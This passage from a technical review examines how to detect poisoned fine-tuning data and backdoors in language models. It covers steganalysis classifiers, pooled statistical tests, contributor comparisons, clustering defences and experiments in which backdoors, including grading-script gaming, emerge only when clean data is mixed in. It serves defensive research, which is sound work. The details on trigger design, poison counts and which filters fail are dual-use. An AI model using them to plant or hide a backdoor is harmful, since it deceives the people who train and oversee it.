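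Fine-tuning a large language model made much more difference. Bai and colleagues trained Llama-7B to answer whether a given sentence was steganographic. They trained only about 4 million added weights and left the original 6.7 billion unchanged. The model still flagged about 13% of the human-written reviews in the arithmetic-coding test.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Steganalysis via LLMs*, tried both this question-and-answer format and a version that replaces the written answer with a numerical score. The two were about equally accurate, but the scoring version took half as long to train. Accuracy was 92% to 99% on stegotext from an older neural system at five bits per word. On stegotext from LLsM, a system that uses a large language model fine-tuned on text by GPT-4, the better version reached 71% to 75% at one bit per word and 73% to 84% at two, while FCN stayed between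 51% and 60%. Each test used only about 400 texts, half of them stegotexts, so differences of two or three points between detectors mean little.

Llama-7B and GPT-2 are several generations old, and both sides now have better models. In their 2026 survey of 60 neural detectors, Yan and colleagues found only five that can use a large language model, and they describe this approach as underexplored. The figures above are therefore a poor guide to what a current model could achieve.

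*STLC-KG* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tried to detect errors of sense as well as style. It linked the words of each text to ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, and combined these links with the output of a language model with 6 billion parameters. One of its examples is a sentence in which Steve Jobs presents new technology at the launch of the iPhone 5, which took place after his death. On balanced sets with about 3.5 to 3.9 bits per word, the language model alone reached 75% to 84% accuracy, and adding common-sense relations raised this by about two points. People also make such mistakes. Another of the paper's examples, a singular noun with a plural verb, is common among people writing in a second language. Fluent poison need not contain any such errors.

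### Cues unrelated to the hidden message

High accuracy does not show which difference the classifier used. It may have detected truncated word choice, which tends to make Huffman stegotext too predictable. In the data from Bai and colleagues, human film reviews had an average perplexity of 254, compared with 119 for Huffman stegotexts, 262 for arithmetic coding and 256 for grouping. The four older detectors in the table scored 7 to 15 points higher on Huffman stegotexts than on the others, which suggests that they relied heavily on predictability. A test that flags text with unusually low perplexity would use some of the same evidence without labelled stegotext. The gap was less than two points for the fine-tuned Llama, so that model must have learned something else as well.

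A classifier may also rely on how a text ends. Yan and colleagues note that experimental systems usually stop generating text as soon as they have hidden the last bit, which can leave an obviously unnatural text. A classifier could then score well just by detecting missing full stops. Researchers could check for this by cutting cover texts and stegotexts at comparable points and testing the detector again. A poisoned example doesn't have to hide a message of fixed length, so it has no similar reason to break off, and a detector that relied on endings would be useless against it.

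The third cue, authorship, matters most for fine-tuning data. Bai and colleagues tested a more general version of their detector on Discop, a scheme that exactly preserves the language model's probabilities. The detector caught 76% of the stegotexts and flagged 5% of the human film reviews, an accuracy of 85.4%. Discop leaves no statistical trace of the message, so the detector must have recognised machine writing, perhaps helped by the endings. With the same settings and endings, it would also flag about 76% of ordinary, harmless GPT-2 reviews.

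Detection fails when the same model writes both the cover texts and the stegotexts. In *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1,000 of each, and three neural detectors had error rates close to 50%, no better than guessing. The detectors had only about 1,200 texts to learn from, so they might have missed a faint difference. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) presents another scheme with zero divergence from the model's output, and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa detectors were again right about half the time, as the theory predicts.

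*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) draws the same distinction for tools that detect machine-written text, such as DetectGPT and Binoculars. A tool that can tell human from machine writing may not be able to tell apart two outputs of the same model when only one carries a payload.

### New sources, mixed methods and few examples

A classifier trained on one kind of text often does worse on another. To build a detector for general use, Bai and colleagues trained Llama-7B on film reviews with arithmetic coding and tweets with Huffman coding, plus equal numbers of human texts from both sources. They tested it on these sources and three new ones. The last column covers arithmetic coding, Huffman coding and grouping.

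| Text source | In the training data? | False-alarm rate | Hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Yes | 5.3% | 84–94% |
| Another set of film reviews | No | 3.3% | 92–99% |
| News | No | 12.4% | 67–76% |
| Tweets | Yes | 21.7% | 77–82% |
| "Commonsense" set | No | 22.5% | 69–76% |

The same detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 23%. On news, the general detector was 77% to 82% accurate, while versions trained on news were 88% to 90% accurate. At the news rates, even with the higher hit rate, only about 3% of the flagged examples would be poisoned in a dataset with 50 poisoned examples among 10,000.

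In other tests by Bai and colleagues, Llama's detection performance barely dropped when they trained it on arithmetic coding and tested it on grouping, or the reverse, but it dropped a good deal when the text source changed. Both embedding methods closely follow the probabilities of the model that generates the text, so this doesn't show that a detector would transfer between methods that alter text in very different ways.

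Mixing several methods in the training and test data can also reduce accuracy. The detector from Wang and colleagues scored 84% to 85% on film reviews when each set contained one embedding method, but 75% when the set combined both methods. Tang and colleagues got only 68% when they mixed settings of LLsM. A defender who doesn't know what kind of poison to expect faces a similar mixture.

Short, fluent texts are the hardest to classify. Bai and colleagues report accuracy below 80% for sentences with fewer than 10 tokens and at least 90% for those with more than 20. Among sentences of the same length, their detector made more mistakes on those with lower perplexity. Many fine-tuning responses are short, and fluent poison may have low perplexity, so similar errors are likely when screening fine-tuning data.

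With few labelled examples, accuracy drops further. Bai and colleagues also report that ChatGPT, with 32 labelled sentences in its prompt, had an accuracy of 49% to 70% across all the sets. On film reviews with arithmetic coding, it caught 93% of the stegotexts but also flagged about 60% of the human sentences.

One way to manage with fewer labels is to train a network to predict words in unlabelled text before teaching it to classify, as Yi and colleagues did. They recommend this for collections in which cover texts outnumber stegotexts. *FADRW* (2026) addresses extreme imbalance by changing how much weight each example gets during training. Both approaches still need some stegotext made by the method the analyst wants to detect, or by a similar one.

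### What a defender would need to label

A defender rarely has labelled samples of the poison an attacker will use. The defender can instead train a classifier on planted poison like that used to validate a screen, but the classifier may learn to recognise only the planted kind. To check for this, the defender can leave one kind of trace, such as unusual syntax, out of the training data and then measure the hit rate on it. Even labelled samples of the right poison may not be enough. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on known poison, and it did only modestly better than guessing.

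The clean examples need as much care as the poisoned ones, because if the two groups come from different models, the classifier can learn to tell the models apart. Both groups should have the same author and similar prompts and lengths, so that the planted behaviour is the main remaining difference. This advice is based on experience with stegotext, and no trial described here tests it on poisoned data.

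A detector of machine-written text can be useful if a dataset should contain only human prose. Fifty model-written examples among 10,000 customer letters written by people would be worth checking, though some honest contributors use language models to polish their writing. In a synthetic dataset, where a model also wrote the clean responses, the detector would flag most of the data or almost none of it.

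A classifier could take the prompt and response together as input, which ordinary steganalysis tools do not do. This might help it detect responses that fit their prompts badly, but it would still miss a backdoor triggered by an ordinary topic, because each prompt-response pair looks normal by itself.

### Hidden preferences in number sequences

Training data can affect a model even when a classifier can barely distinguish that data from clean data. This happens in subliminal learning, where a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model's output that is unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher that preferred a particular animal could pass on the preference through number sequences, even after they filtered out any references to it.

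van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with smaller public models. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and compared it with a control student, whose data came from a teacher without the preference. The strongest example they give involves a politician. After training on number sequences from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. Some preferences moved the other way, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on the corresponding sequences.

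They also trained a logistic-regression probe, a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence from a set of features, to separate the number sequences of a teacher with a preference from those of the control teacher. It reached an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random example of the target class higher than a random example of the other class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.53 would put the group averages about a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 6% of the sequences that carried the preference.

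The numbers were far from evenly distributed. Both teachers overused runs of consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. An inspector who compared the datasets with truly random numbers would have found both abnormal and learned nothing about the preference.

In another result, the amount of information a text could hold did not predict how strongly it changed the student, which limits the comparison with steganography. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect, because a one-digit number has less room for hidden information than a three-digit one, but the effect grew stronger for almost every animal. They suggest that shorter numbers may concentrate the signal in fewer distinct tokens.

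This evidence comes from a similar test and has two main weaknesses as a guide to fluent poison. First, the data were number sequences. Prose offers a classifier many more features to compare but also varies more for harmless reasons, so the AUC for prose could be higher or lower. Second, the probe was very simple. The student and teacher started from the same model, and the student may have responded to peculiarities of that model that the probe's features did not capture. The result therefore does not rule out detection by a stronger classifier, but it shows that training can have a large effect even when a basic classifier can barely tell single examples apart.

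### Anomaly detectors on crowdsourced data

Unsupervised anomaly detectors need no labelled poison, because they learn what most of the data looks like and flag whatever fits worst. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three of them on mathematics data with 5,040 clean examples and 100 fluent poisoned ones, which were meant to make the trained model reveal other contributors' questions. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains on artificial tasks about tokens and whole sequences, and SIK converts each text's embedding into a sparser set of features. Furukawa and Oprea also used a language model to assess each example for relevance, safety, privacy and similar qualities. The table gives the F1 scores.

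| Method | Prompts only | Responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | not tested | not tested | 0.024 |

Five of the nine detector configurations found no poison. Flagging 2% of the examples at random would give an F1 of about 0.02, so the judge and the single SIK success were no better than chance. DATE caught 40% of the poisoned prompts, but its precision was 2%, the same as the share of poison in the data. It must therefore have flagged about 40% of all prompts, and flagging that many at random would catch as much poison.

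CVDD did much better on responses than on prompts, where it found nothing. Its precision on responses was 37%, roughly nineteen times that of random selection, and its recall was 39%. These figures imply that it caught about 38 poisoned examples and raised 65 false alarms. The poisoned responses were a different kind of text from the worked solutions around them, which may explain the result. But a defender without labels would not know to trust the detector on responses rather than prompts. Furukawa and Oprea also set the detectors to flag 2% of the data because they knew that 2% was poisoned, and a defender would have to guess that figure.

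The trial tested detectors directly on poisoned fine-tuning data, but they were general anomaly detectors, not steganalysis tools. Even the best configuration would leave about 60 poisoned examples. In another run, Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 were enough to make one model reproduce 8.8% of training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%. A model trained on the filtered dataset would therefore probably still leak training questions, although only retraining on it could confirm that.

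## Testing the dataset as a whole

Most of the detectors described so far judge one example at a time. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that this approach has a general limit, because examples that each look harmless can still teach a model harmful behaviour. But a difference too small to see in any one example can be obvious in the average of thousands. In the number-sequence experiment by van der Weijden and colleagues, the probe's scores for the two teachers differed by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is almost useless for sorting single sequences. If a defender scored 10,000 new sequences from each teacher, however, the gap between the two averages would be about seven times its standard error. The defender could then be sure that the two sets differed, but wouldn't know the reason.

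### Pooled steganalysis

Steganalysts first studied this problem with digital images. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagines that the police have seized a computer with many pictures on it. If they run a detector on every picture, they will get many positive results even if the owner has hidden nothing. They therefore need to combine the scores into one verdict on whether any of the pictures contain hidden data, but they don't have to say which ones do.

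Ker compared three main ways to combine the scores. The sign test counts how many pictures score above zero, which should be about half if the owner has hidden nothing. It doesn't use the size of the scores, so it does badly when a few pictures hold the whole payload. Averaging does use their size, and the average responds to the total amount hidden, however the owner has spread it. The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better a mixture of clean and altered pictures explains the scores than clean pictures alone. It can be the most powerful of the three, but the police must know how clean scores are distributed, and the calculation is harder.

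Ker tested these methods on 14,000 greyscale photographs, in batches of 10 to 4,000. Taking the average generally worked best. When the payload was 1% of what the pictures could hold, detection was unreliable with 10 pictures. At 0.3% it was unreliable with 100, and at 0.1% with 1,000. In larger batches, the false-alarm rate fell quickly. Cutting the payload to about a third thus required about ten times as many pictures.

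### How the evidence adds up

The same arithmetic applies to a fine-tuning set, although no trial described here has applied Ker's tests to one. Suppose the defender scales the scores so that clean examples have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Of n examples, m are poisoned, and the poison raises each of their scores by d on average. The sum of all the scores is then m·d higher than expected. If the examples are independent and the poisoned scores vary about as much as the clean ones, the sum has a standard deviation of √n. Dividing one by the other gives the pooled score:

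z = m·d / √n

The table shows what happens as the dataset grows, with d = 2. In one case the number of poisoned examples stays at 250, and in the other their share stays at 2.5%.

| Examples in the dataset | z with 250 poisoned | z with 2.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 50 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a pooled test would almost always detect the poison when z is 5, about half the time when z is 1.6, and only 13% of the time when z is 0.5. If the poisoned share π is fixed, z = π·d·√n, so the poison becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows.

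For a dataset of a given size, z depends only on m·d, the number of poisoned examples times their shift. In a dataset of 10,000, 250 poisoned examples with a shift of 2 and 2,500 with a shift of 0.2 both give a z of 5. A test of single examples with a 5% false alarm rate would catch 64% of the poisoned examples in the first case but only 7% in the second, so the dataset can fail as a whole even when nearly every poisoned example passes individually.

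Counting very high scores detects a few strong outliers better than averaging does. If clean scores follow a bell curve, 13 or 14 of 10,000 will exceed 3. The 250 strongly shifted examples would add about 39 more, which is over ten times the random variation in the clean count. The 2,500 faint ones would add only about three. Ker similarly argues that counting pictures with very high scores works well against a concentrated payload but is worthless against a thin one. A defender who doesn't know which kind of poisoning to expect can use both statistics and correct for having run two tests.

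Both statistics also depend on how often clean examples get extreme scores. Ker's image detector produced so many extreme scores that the variance of its scores might have been infinite, in which case averaging reduces random error more slowly than the formula assumes. Raw perplexity could cause a similar problem, because a few very odd but harmless texts can dominate the average. Using the logarithm of perplexity, or replacing scores with their ranks, should reduce this problem.

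### The square-root law

For z to stay the same as a dataset grows, m must grow in proportion to √n. This is the idea behind the square-root law of steganographic capacity. Under this law, the amount a sender can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available, so a sender with four times as much space can hide only twice as much.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves a simple version. The cover is a string of n independent bits, and each clean bit has the same fixed probability of being 1. The sender uses m of the bits for the payload, and those have a different probability of being 1. If m grows faster than √n, then for large enough n the warden can detect the payload as reliably as he likes by counting the ones. If m grows more slowly than √n, every detector becomes barely better than guessing as n grows. This second result follows from Cachin's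 bound. The payload changes the distribution of each bit by an amount proportional to m/n, and the divergence per bit is roughly proportional to the square of that. The total over n bits is therefore roughly proportional to m²/n, which shrinks to zero.

The law's most important condition is that the hiding method is imperfect, so that stegotext differs statistically from cover text. If the two match exactly, more text gives a warden no more evidence, and the safe payload can grow in direct proportion to the amount of cover text. The warden must also know what cover text looks like, and the secret key must grow at least in proportion to the message, since a short key leaves too few possible hiding places.

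Independent bits are a poor model of language. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the previous one, as long as the sender's changes are independent of each other. These covers still differ greatly from real prose. According to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), the law is not universal, because the safe payload grows as √n·log n in some models and linearly in others.

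Experiments support the law for images. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, found close agreement with the law for three hiding methods and four detectors. Vlasov (2019), in *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography*, ran similar experiments with newer methods. The law still appeared to hold, although √n·log n may describe modern hiding methods more precisely. Applying the law to text is an inference from these image results, and applying it to poisoned examples is a further inference.

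Poison can also be easier to detect than a hidden message, because the same trigger may recur in every poisoned example, whereas the law applies when nothing marks the altered places. Suppose 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million share a phrase that occurs in only 1,000 examples altogether. If the defender pools the scores of those 1,000 examples alone, z is 500/√1,000, or about 16, instead of 0.5 for the whole dataset. That is well above the z of about 4.7 required after correcting for a search through 20,000 words or phrases. The word–label test benefits for the same reason.

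### A fixed number or a fixed share

More data can make a pooled test stronger or weaker, depending on how much poison an attacker needs, and two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on that amount. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

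They found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied when a trigger was present. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. But if that number stayed fixed, the increase would divide the pooled z by about ten, so the test would be much less likely to detect the attack.

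These results concern the amount of poison and provide little evidence about how visible it is. Gibberish is easy to detect one document at a time, and the fine-tuning poison contained openly harmful answers. An attack using fluent poison might require more examples.

Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered instead. They trained Gemma-3 on sets of 5,000 or 10,000 examples that mixed clean data with poison favouring Catholicism. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. If attacks of this kind need a fixed share, they become easier to detect in larger datasets. With 40% poison and a shift of only 0.1 per poisoned example, z would be 2.8 for the smaller set and 4.0 for the larger one. This pattern comes from one model and one target, and the attack's success also depended on the kind of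 prompt.

A difference between the two attacks might explain the disagreement, though neither group tested this. Souly and colleagues planted a behaviour that depended on a trigger. Clean examples lack the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the behaviour. In their mixing experiment, Draganov and colleagues used poison meant to change the model's general preferences, and every clean example could shift those preferences back towards normal. A defender can't rely on either pattern and should expect a pooled test to miss backdoors that need only a few hundred examples in a very large dataset.

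There is some direct evidence that examining the whole dataset helps when poison is spread throughout it. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, report an unsupervised method that identifies the planted trait in the datasets from Draganov and colleagues, where filters that check one example at a time had found almost nothing. Its success means that the data contained a usable signal, although the method is not a steganalysis test.

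### A slightly wrong reference

If a mismatched reference makes clean examples score 0.05 standard deviations too high, 10,000 of them give a z of 5, the same as 250 poisoned examples with a shift of 2 would give in a dataset of that size. In a dataset of a million examples, the mismatch gives a z of 50, while 250 poisoned examples would add only 0.5.

Ker had this problem with his image detector. Its average error was only 0.00018 on the photographs in his main experiments, but 0.005 or more on some other types of image. The larger error caused a great many false alarms in the pooled tests. He notes that this bias looks just like a small payload in every picture.

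He suggests two remedies, and both have drawbacks. The defender can decide how large a harmless bias could be and subtract it before testing. If this allowance is 0.05 and the poison shifts scores by 2, the test can't detect poison that makes up less than 2.5% of the data. The defender can instead ignore drift in the average and look only for a separate cluster of high scores. In the example above, a mismatch of 0.05 raises the expected number of clean scores above 3 from 13.5 to about 16, a small change compared with the 39 that the strongly shifted poison would add. This second test can't detect a faint shift in every example, however. It also fails if clean scores are more spread out than expected, since a standard deviation 10% larger than the reference would raise the expected number of clean scores above 3 to about 32.

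The reference text must also be large enough. The formula for z treats the clean average as known, but the defender has to estimate it. With 10,000 examples and a reference of 1,000 texts, the random error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/10,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.033. An average shift of 0.05 then gives a z of 1.5 instead of 5, and adding more examples to the dataset would hardly raise z.

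### Comparing one contributor with the rest

If the defender knows who supplied each example, they can test each supplier's examples using the rest of the dataset as the reference. This is a two-sample test, with the null hypothesis that both groups of examples come from the same distribution. Steganalysts face a similar task when they look for one guilty sender among many innocent ones, and the survey *Steganographer Identification* (2019) treats the methods for this as a form of pooled steganalysis.

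Suppose 50 contributors each supply 200 examples, and one of them supplies all 50 poisoned examples in the dataset, each with a shift of 2. Over the whole dataset, z is only 1. But the poisoned examples raise that contributor's average by 0.5, and the random error of the difference between that average and the average for everyone else is √(1/200 + 1/9,800), or about 0.07. That gives a z of 7, well above the cut-off of about 3.3 needed for 50 comparisons. If every contributor had supplied one poisoned example instead, all their averages would have risen equally, and comparing them would not reveal the poisoning.

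Honest contributors also differ from one another in subject, style and ability. If their true averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the guilty contributor's z falls from 7 to about 1.6, because an excess of 0.5 is no longer unusual. The defender should therefore judge each contributor against the normal variation between contributors, preferably those who did the same task.

Comparing averages can also miss other differences, such as in spread. In one of the document collections in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, the planted texts stood out because their perplexity varied so little. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would suit this case because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it responds to differences in spread as well as in the average.

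The defender can also train a classifier to tell the contributor's examples from a random sample of everyone else's, then test it on examples it has not seen. With 100 test examples from each group, an accuracy of 60% would be nearly three standard errors above chance. This test needs no labelled poison and can detect differences that the defender did not think to measure. The classifier will also detect an honest contributor's favourite phrases, so a positive result is a reason to read that contributor's examples, not to delete them.

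### Poison that needs clean data

Even a careful test of one contributor's data can't show that the data is safe to use. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect by themselves can plant a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German. Every prompt for these lists mentioned the same user name, which was the trigger. The same model wrote the clean lists without the instruction, for prompts with other names or none. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model and asked them ordinary questions.

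After training on the poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still had no effect, so longer training does not explain the difference. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers, so a lack of poison does not explain it either. When the total stayed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and absent when all of them were.

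Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in quite different settings. The table shows how often the unwanted behaviour occurred with the trigger present.

| Experiment | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, Qwen3-8B: answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Number lists, Gemma-3-4b-it: answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B: 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
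| Gaming a grading script, Qwen3-8B: misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier: digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the grading-script experiment, the training set always had 970 examples, so the mixture that produced 15.7% misaligned answers contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the set that produced 6.7%. The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

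The backdoor depended on a contrast with the clean data. The German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, but the backdoor survived in a weaker form when they replaced only half. Removing the names from all the prompts also eliminated the effect.

A simple regression model offers an explanation. Each poisoned example contains two features that could account for the unwanted trait: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Let t be the weight that the trained model gives to the task and s the weight it gives to the trigger. With m poisoned and k clean examples, training minimises

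m·(1 − t − s)² + (a + q·k)·t² + c·s²

The first term pushes the two weights to add up to 1 on the poisoned examples. The constants a and c represent the cost of moving each weight away from the original model, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The solution satisfies (a + q·k)·t = c·s, which gives

s = 1 / [1 + c/m + c/(a + q·k)]

The task feature affects the whole prompt and response, while the trigger is only a name, so Clarke and colleagues assume that the task is much easier for the model to use. They set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the task gets 30 times as much weight as the trigger, and s is only 0.03, because the model has learned to associate German with number lists and an ordinary question with the trigger name contains none. Clean number lists without German make that association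 harder to learn. With 100,000 of them and q = 1, s rises to 0.76.

The formula also implies that s stays low when there are too few poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. With 500 poisoned examples, s can't exceed 0.25. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B began to learn the backdoor at about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. The same share of poison could succeed in a large dataset and fail in a small one, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict whether the poisoning will work.

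The fit is only approximate. In the model, the effect is strongest near 50% poison, compared with 30% in the experiment. The model also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor without clean data when there were 50,000 or more poisoned lists. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments used two small language models and poison that Clarke and colleagues had constructed. Nearly all of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights. The effect may be weaker or stronger in larger models.

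### Auditing the mixture

In these experiments, a defender who trained a model on a poisoned list on its own and checked whether the model misbehaved would not have detected the poisoning. The total variation argument still holds, but it applies to the complete training set, so the defender has to run the check on the mixture used to train the final model. A repository that hosts a single dataset can't do this for its users, because it doesn't know what other data they will add.

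Statistical tests, by contrast, work better before the poisoned data is mixed with clean data. Suppose each poisoned list shifted some score by 0.1 standard deviations. Compared with a perfect reference, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone would give a pooled z of 7. Adding 100,000 clean lists would reduce z to 1.5, although the same addition took the backdoor from having no effect to working 72% of the time. If the defender had recorded each example's source, a two-sample test of the 5,000 lists against the other 100,000 would still give a z of about 7. These z values are inferred from the arithmetic, since Clarke and colleagues did not test any detectors. They suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates, before combining datasets, but they have not tried it.

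Later stages of training can have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models that work as agents, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Zhang then trained the models with ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Nobody had tampered with this stage, but the planted behaviour earned a higher reward than the models' own attempts, so the attack's success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training and between 13% and 30% on new ones. A defender who had trained a model on the full fine-tuning mixture and tested it before reinforcement learning would have found almost nothing wrong.

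## Checking the responses, the source and the trained model

A steganalysis tool uses only the wording of a text. The owner of a fine-tuning set can also check whether each response is a plausible answer to its prompt, how a model processes the example, and who or what wrote it. However, most of these checks involve running or training a model, and checking who or what wrote an example requires records kept from the start.

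### Clusters of similar responses

Attackers can vary their prompts freely, but many want the model to give much the same output whenever the trigger appears. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents RFTC, a detector based on this observation.

RFTC first has a small reference model answer every prompt. It then splits the dataset's own response into sentences and calculates what percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference model's answer. If any sentence scores below 10%, RFTC treats the example as suspicious. Scoring sentences separately matters because one planted sentence would barely change the score of a long response taken as a whole.

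There are many good ways to answer a prompt, so this filter alone flagged 11% to 15% of the clean examples in the translation tests. RFTC therefore looks for similarities among the suspicious responses. It represents each one as a list of numbers, one per word, using TF-IDF weights. In the basic form, the weight of a word w in a response is

weight = (uses of w in the response) · ln(N / number of responses containing w)

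where N is the number of responses. A word that occurs in every response has a weight of zero, and rarer words count for more. The k-means algorithm then sorts the responses into clusters, by repeatedly assigning each response to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members. RFTC assumes that the most scattered cluster is clean and deletes all the others.

Chen and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, with 1%, 2% or 5% poison. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections and an unusual sentence structure. In the main tests, RFTC caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poison and raised almost no false alarms. Without filtering, the attacks succeeded 80% to 99% of the time against Llama-2-7B, but they never succeeded when the model was trained on the filtered data. In a separate trial with rare-word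 triggers and 1% poison, however, RFTC caught only 65% of the poison.

The check took 203 billion arithmetic operations per example, compared with 1,103 billion for ONION. Clustering without the reference model flagged 23% to 44% of clean examples when 1% of the data was poisoned, and a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory could not cluster the larger translation set.

Chen and colleagues also tried the active warden's approach of translating each prompt into another language and back. This removed about 99% of the interjection triggers from the translation data, but the attack still succeeded 72% of the time on one set and 58% on the other. They attribute such failures to the malicious responses that remained in the data.

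These results are direct evidence about poisoned fine-tuning data, but every poisoned response contained a fixed malicious phrase. Suppose RFTC clusters 1,500 suspicious responses, and 100 of them share a six-word phrase that occurs nowhere else. Each word of the phrase has a weight of ln(15), or 2.7. If each response also has eight words of its own with a weight of 4, any two of the 100 have a cosine similarity of about 0.26, on a scale from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical wording. Without the shared phrase, their similarity would be zero. Responses that express one opinion in many ways would therefore form a much looser cluster, if they formed one at all.

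RFTC never flags a poisoned response as suspicious if it resembles what the reference model would have written. If the prompts are open-ended, even good answers may share little wording with the reference, and nearly the whole dataset may go on to the clustering step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers to open questions remains difficult.

Legitimate responses can also form tight clusters. An assistant's standard refusals, for example, may be more alike than any set of poisoned responses. When Chen and colleagues ran RFTC on three datasets without poison, it deleted 0.04% of one, 4.7% of another and 9.4% of the third. A defender should measure this loss before using the detector, because the near-zero false-alarm rates in the main tests came from datasets that contained a tight poisoned cluster.

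### Clusters inside the model

A model may still represent responses with different wording in similar ways. As a neural network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which represent the text in terms of features the network has learned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored classifier gives clean and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It relies on the label's normal features in a clean example and on the trigger in a poisoned one.

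To use activation clustering, a defender trains a model on the suspect data, then runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender groups the examples by label, compresses each list of activations to about ten numbers and uses k-means to split each group in two.

K-means always produces two clusters, even if nobody has poisoned the data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues therefore suggest three ways to check whether one of the clusters is poisoned. The quickest is to compare their sizes, because poisoned examples tend to form a small cluster, whereas clean groups usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30 in their tests. A defender can also calculate a silhouette score, which measures how much closer examples are to their own cluster than to the other one. The most reliable method in their tests was to train a new model without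 the suspicious cluster and see how it labels the removed examples. If it mostly gives them a different label from the one they have in the dataset, they are probably poisoned.

In their only text experiment, 10% of the film reviews labelled "negative" were poisoned. Activation clustering separated these perfectly from the rest, and a model trained without the poisoned reviews classed 95% of them as positive. This was an easy case, because the trigger was an invented word and the poisoned reviews were obviously favourable. A list of each cluster's typical words was useful for people checking the data, because it included the trigger.

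Spectral signatures use the same kind of data but give each example a score. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also train a model on the suspect data and examine each label separately. They subtract the average representation, find the direction v in which the examples vary most, and calculate

score = [(representation − average) · v]²

An example far from the average in that direction gets a high score. The defender estimates the maximum number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each label, and trains a new model on the rest.

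This works if the poison causes the greatest variation. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are a distance Δ apart, the gap between them adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line that joins them. Rarer poison adds less, so it has to lie further away to stand out. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

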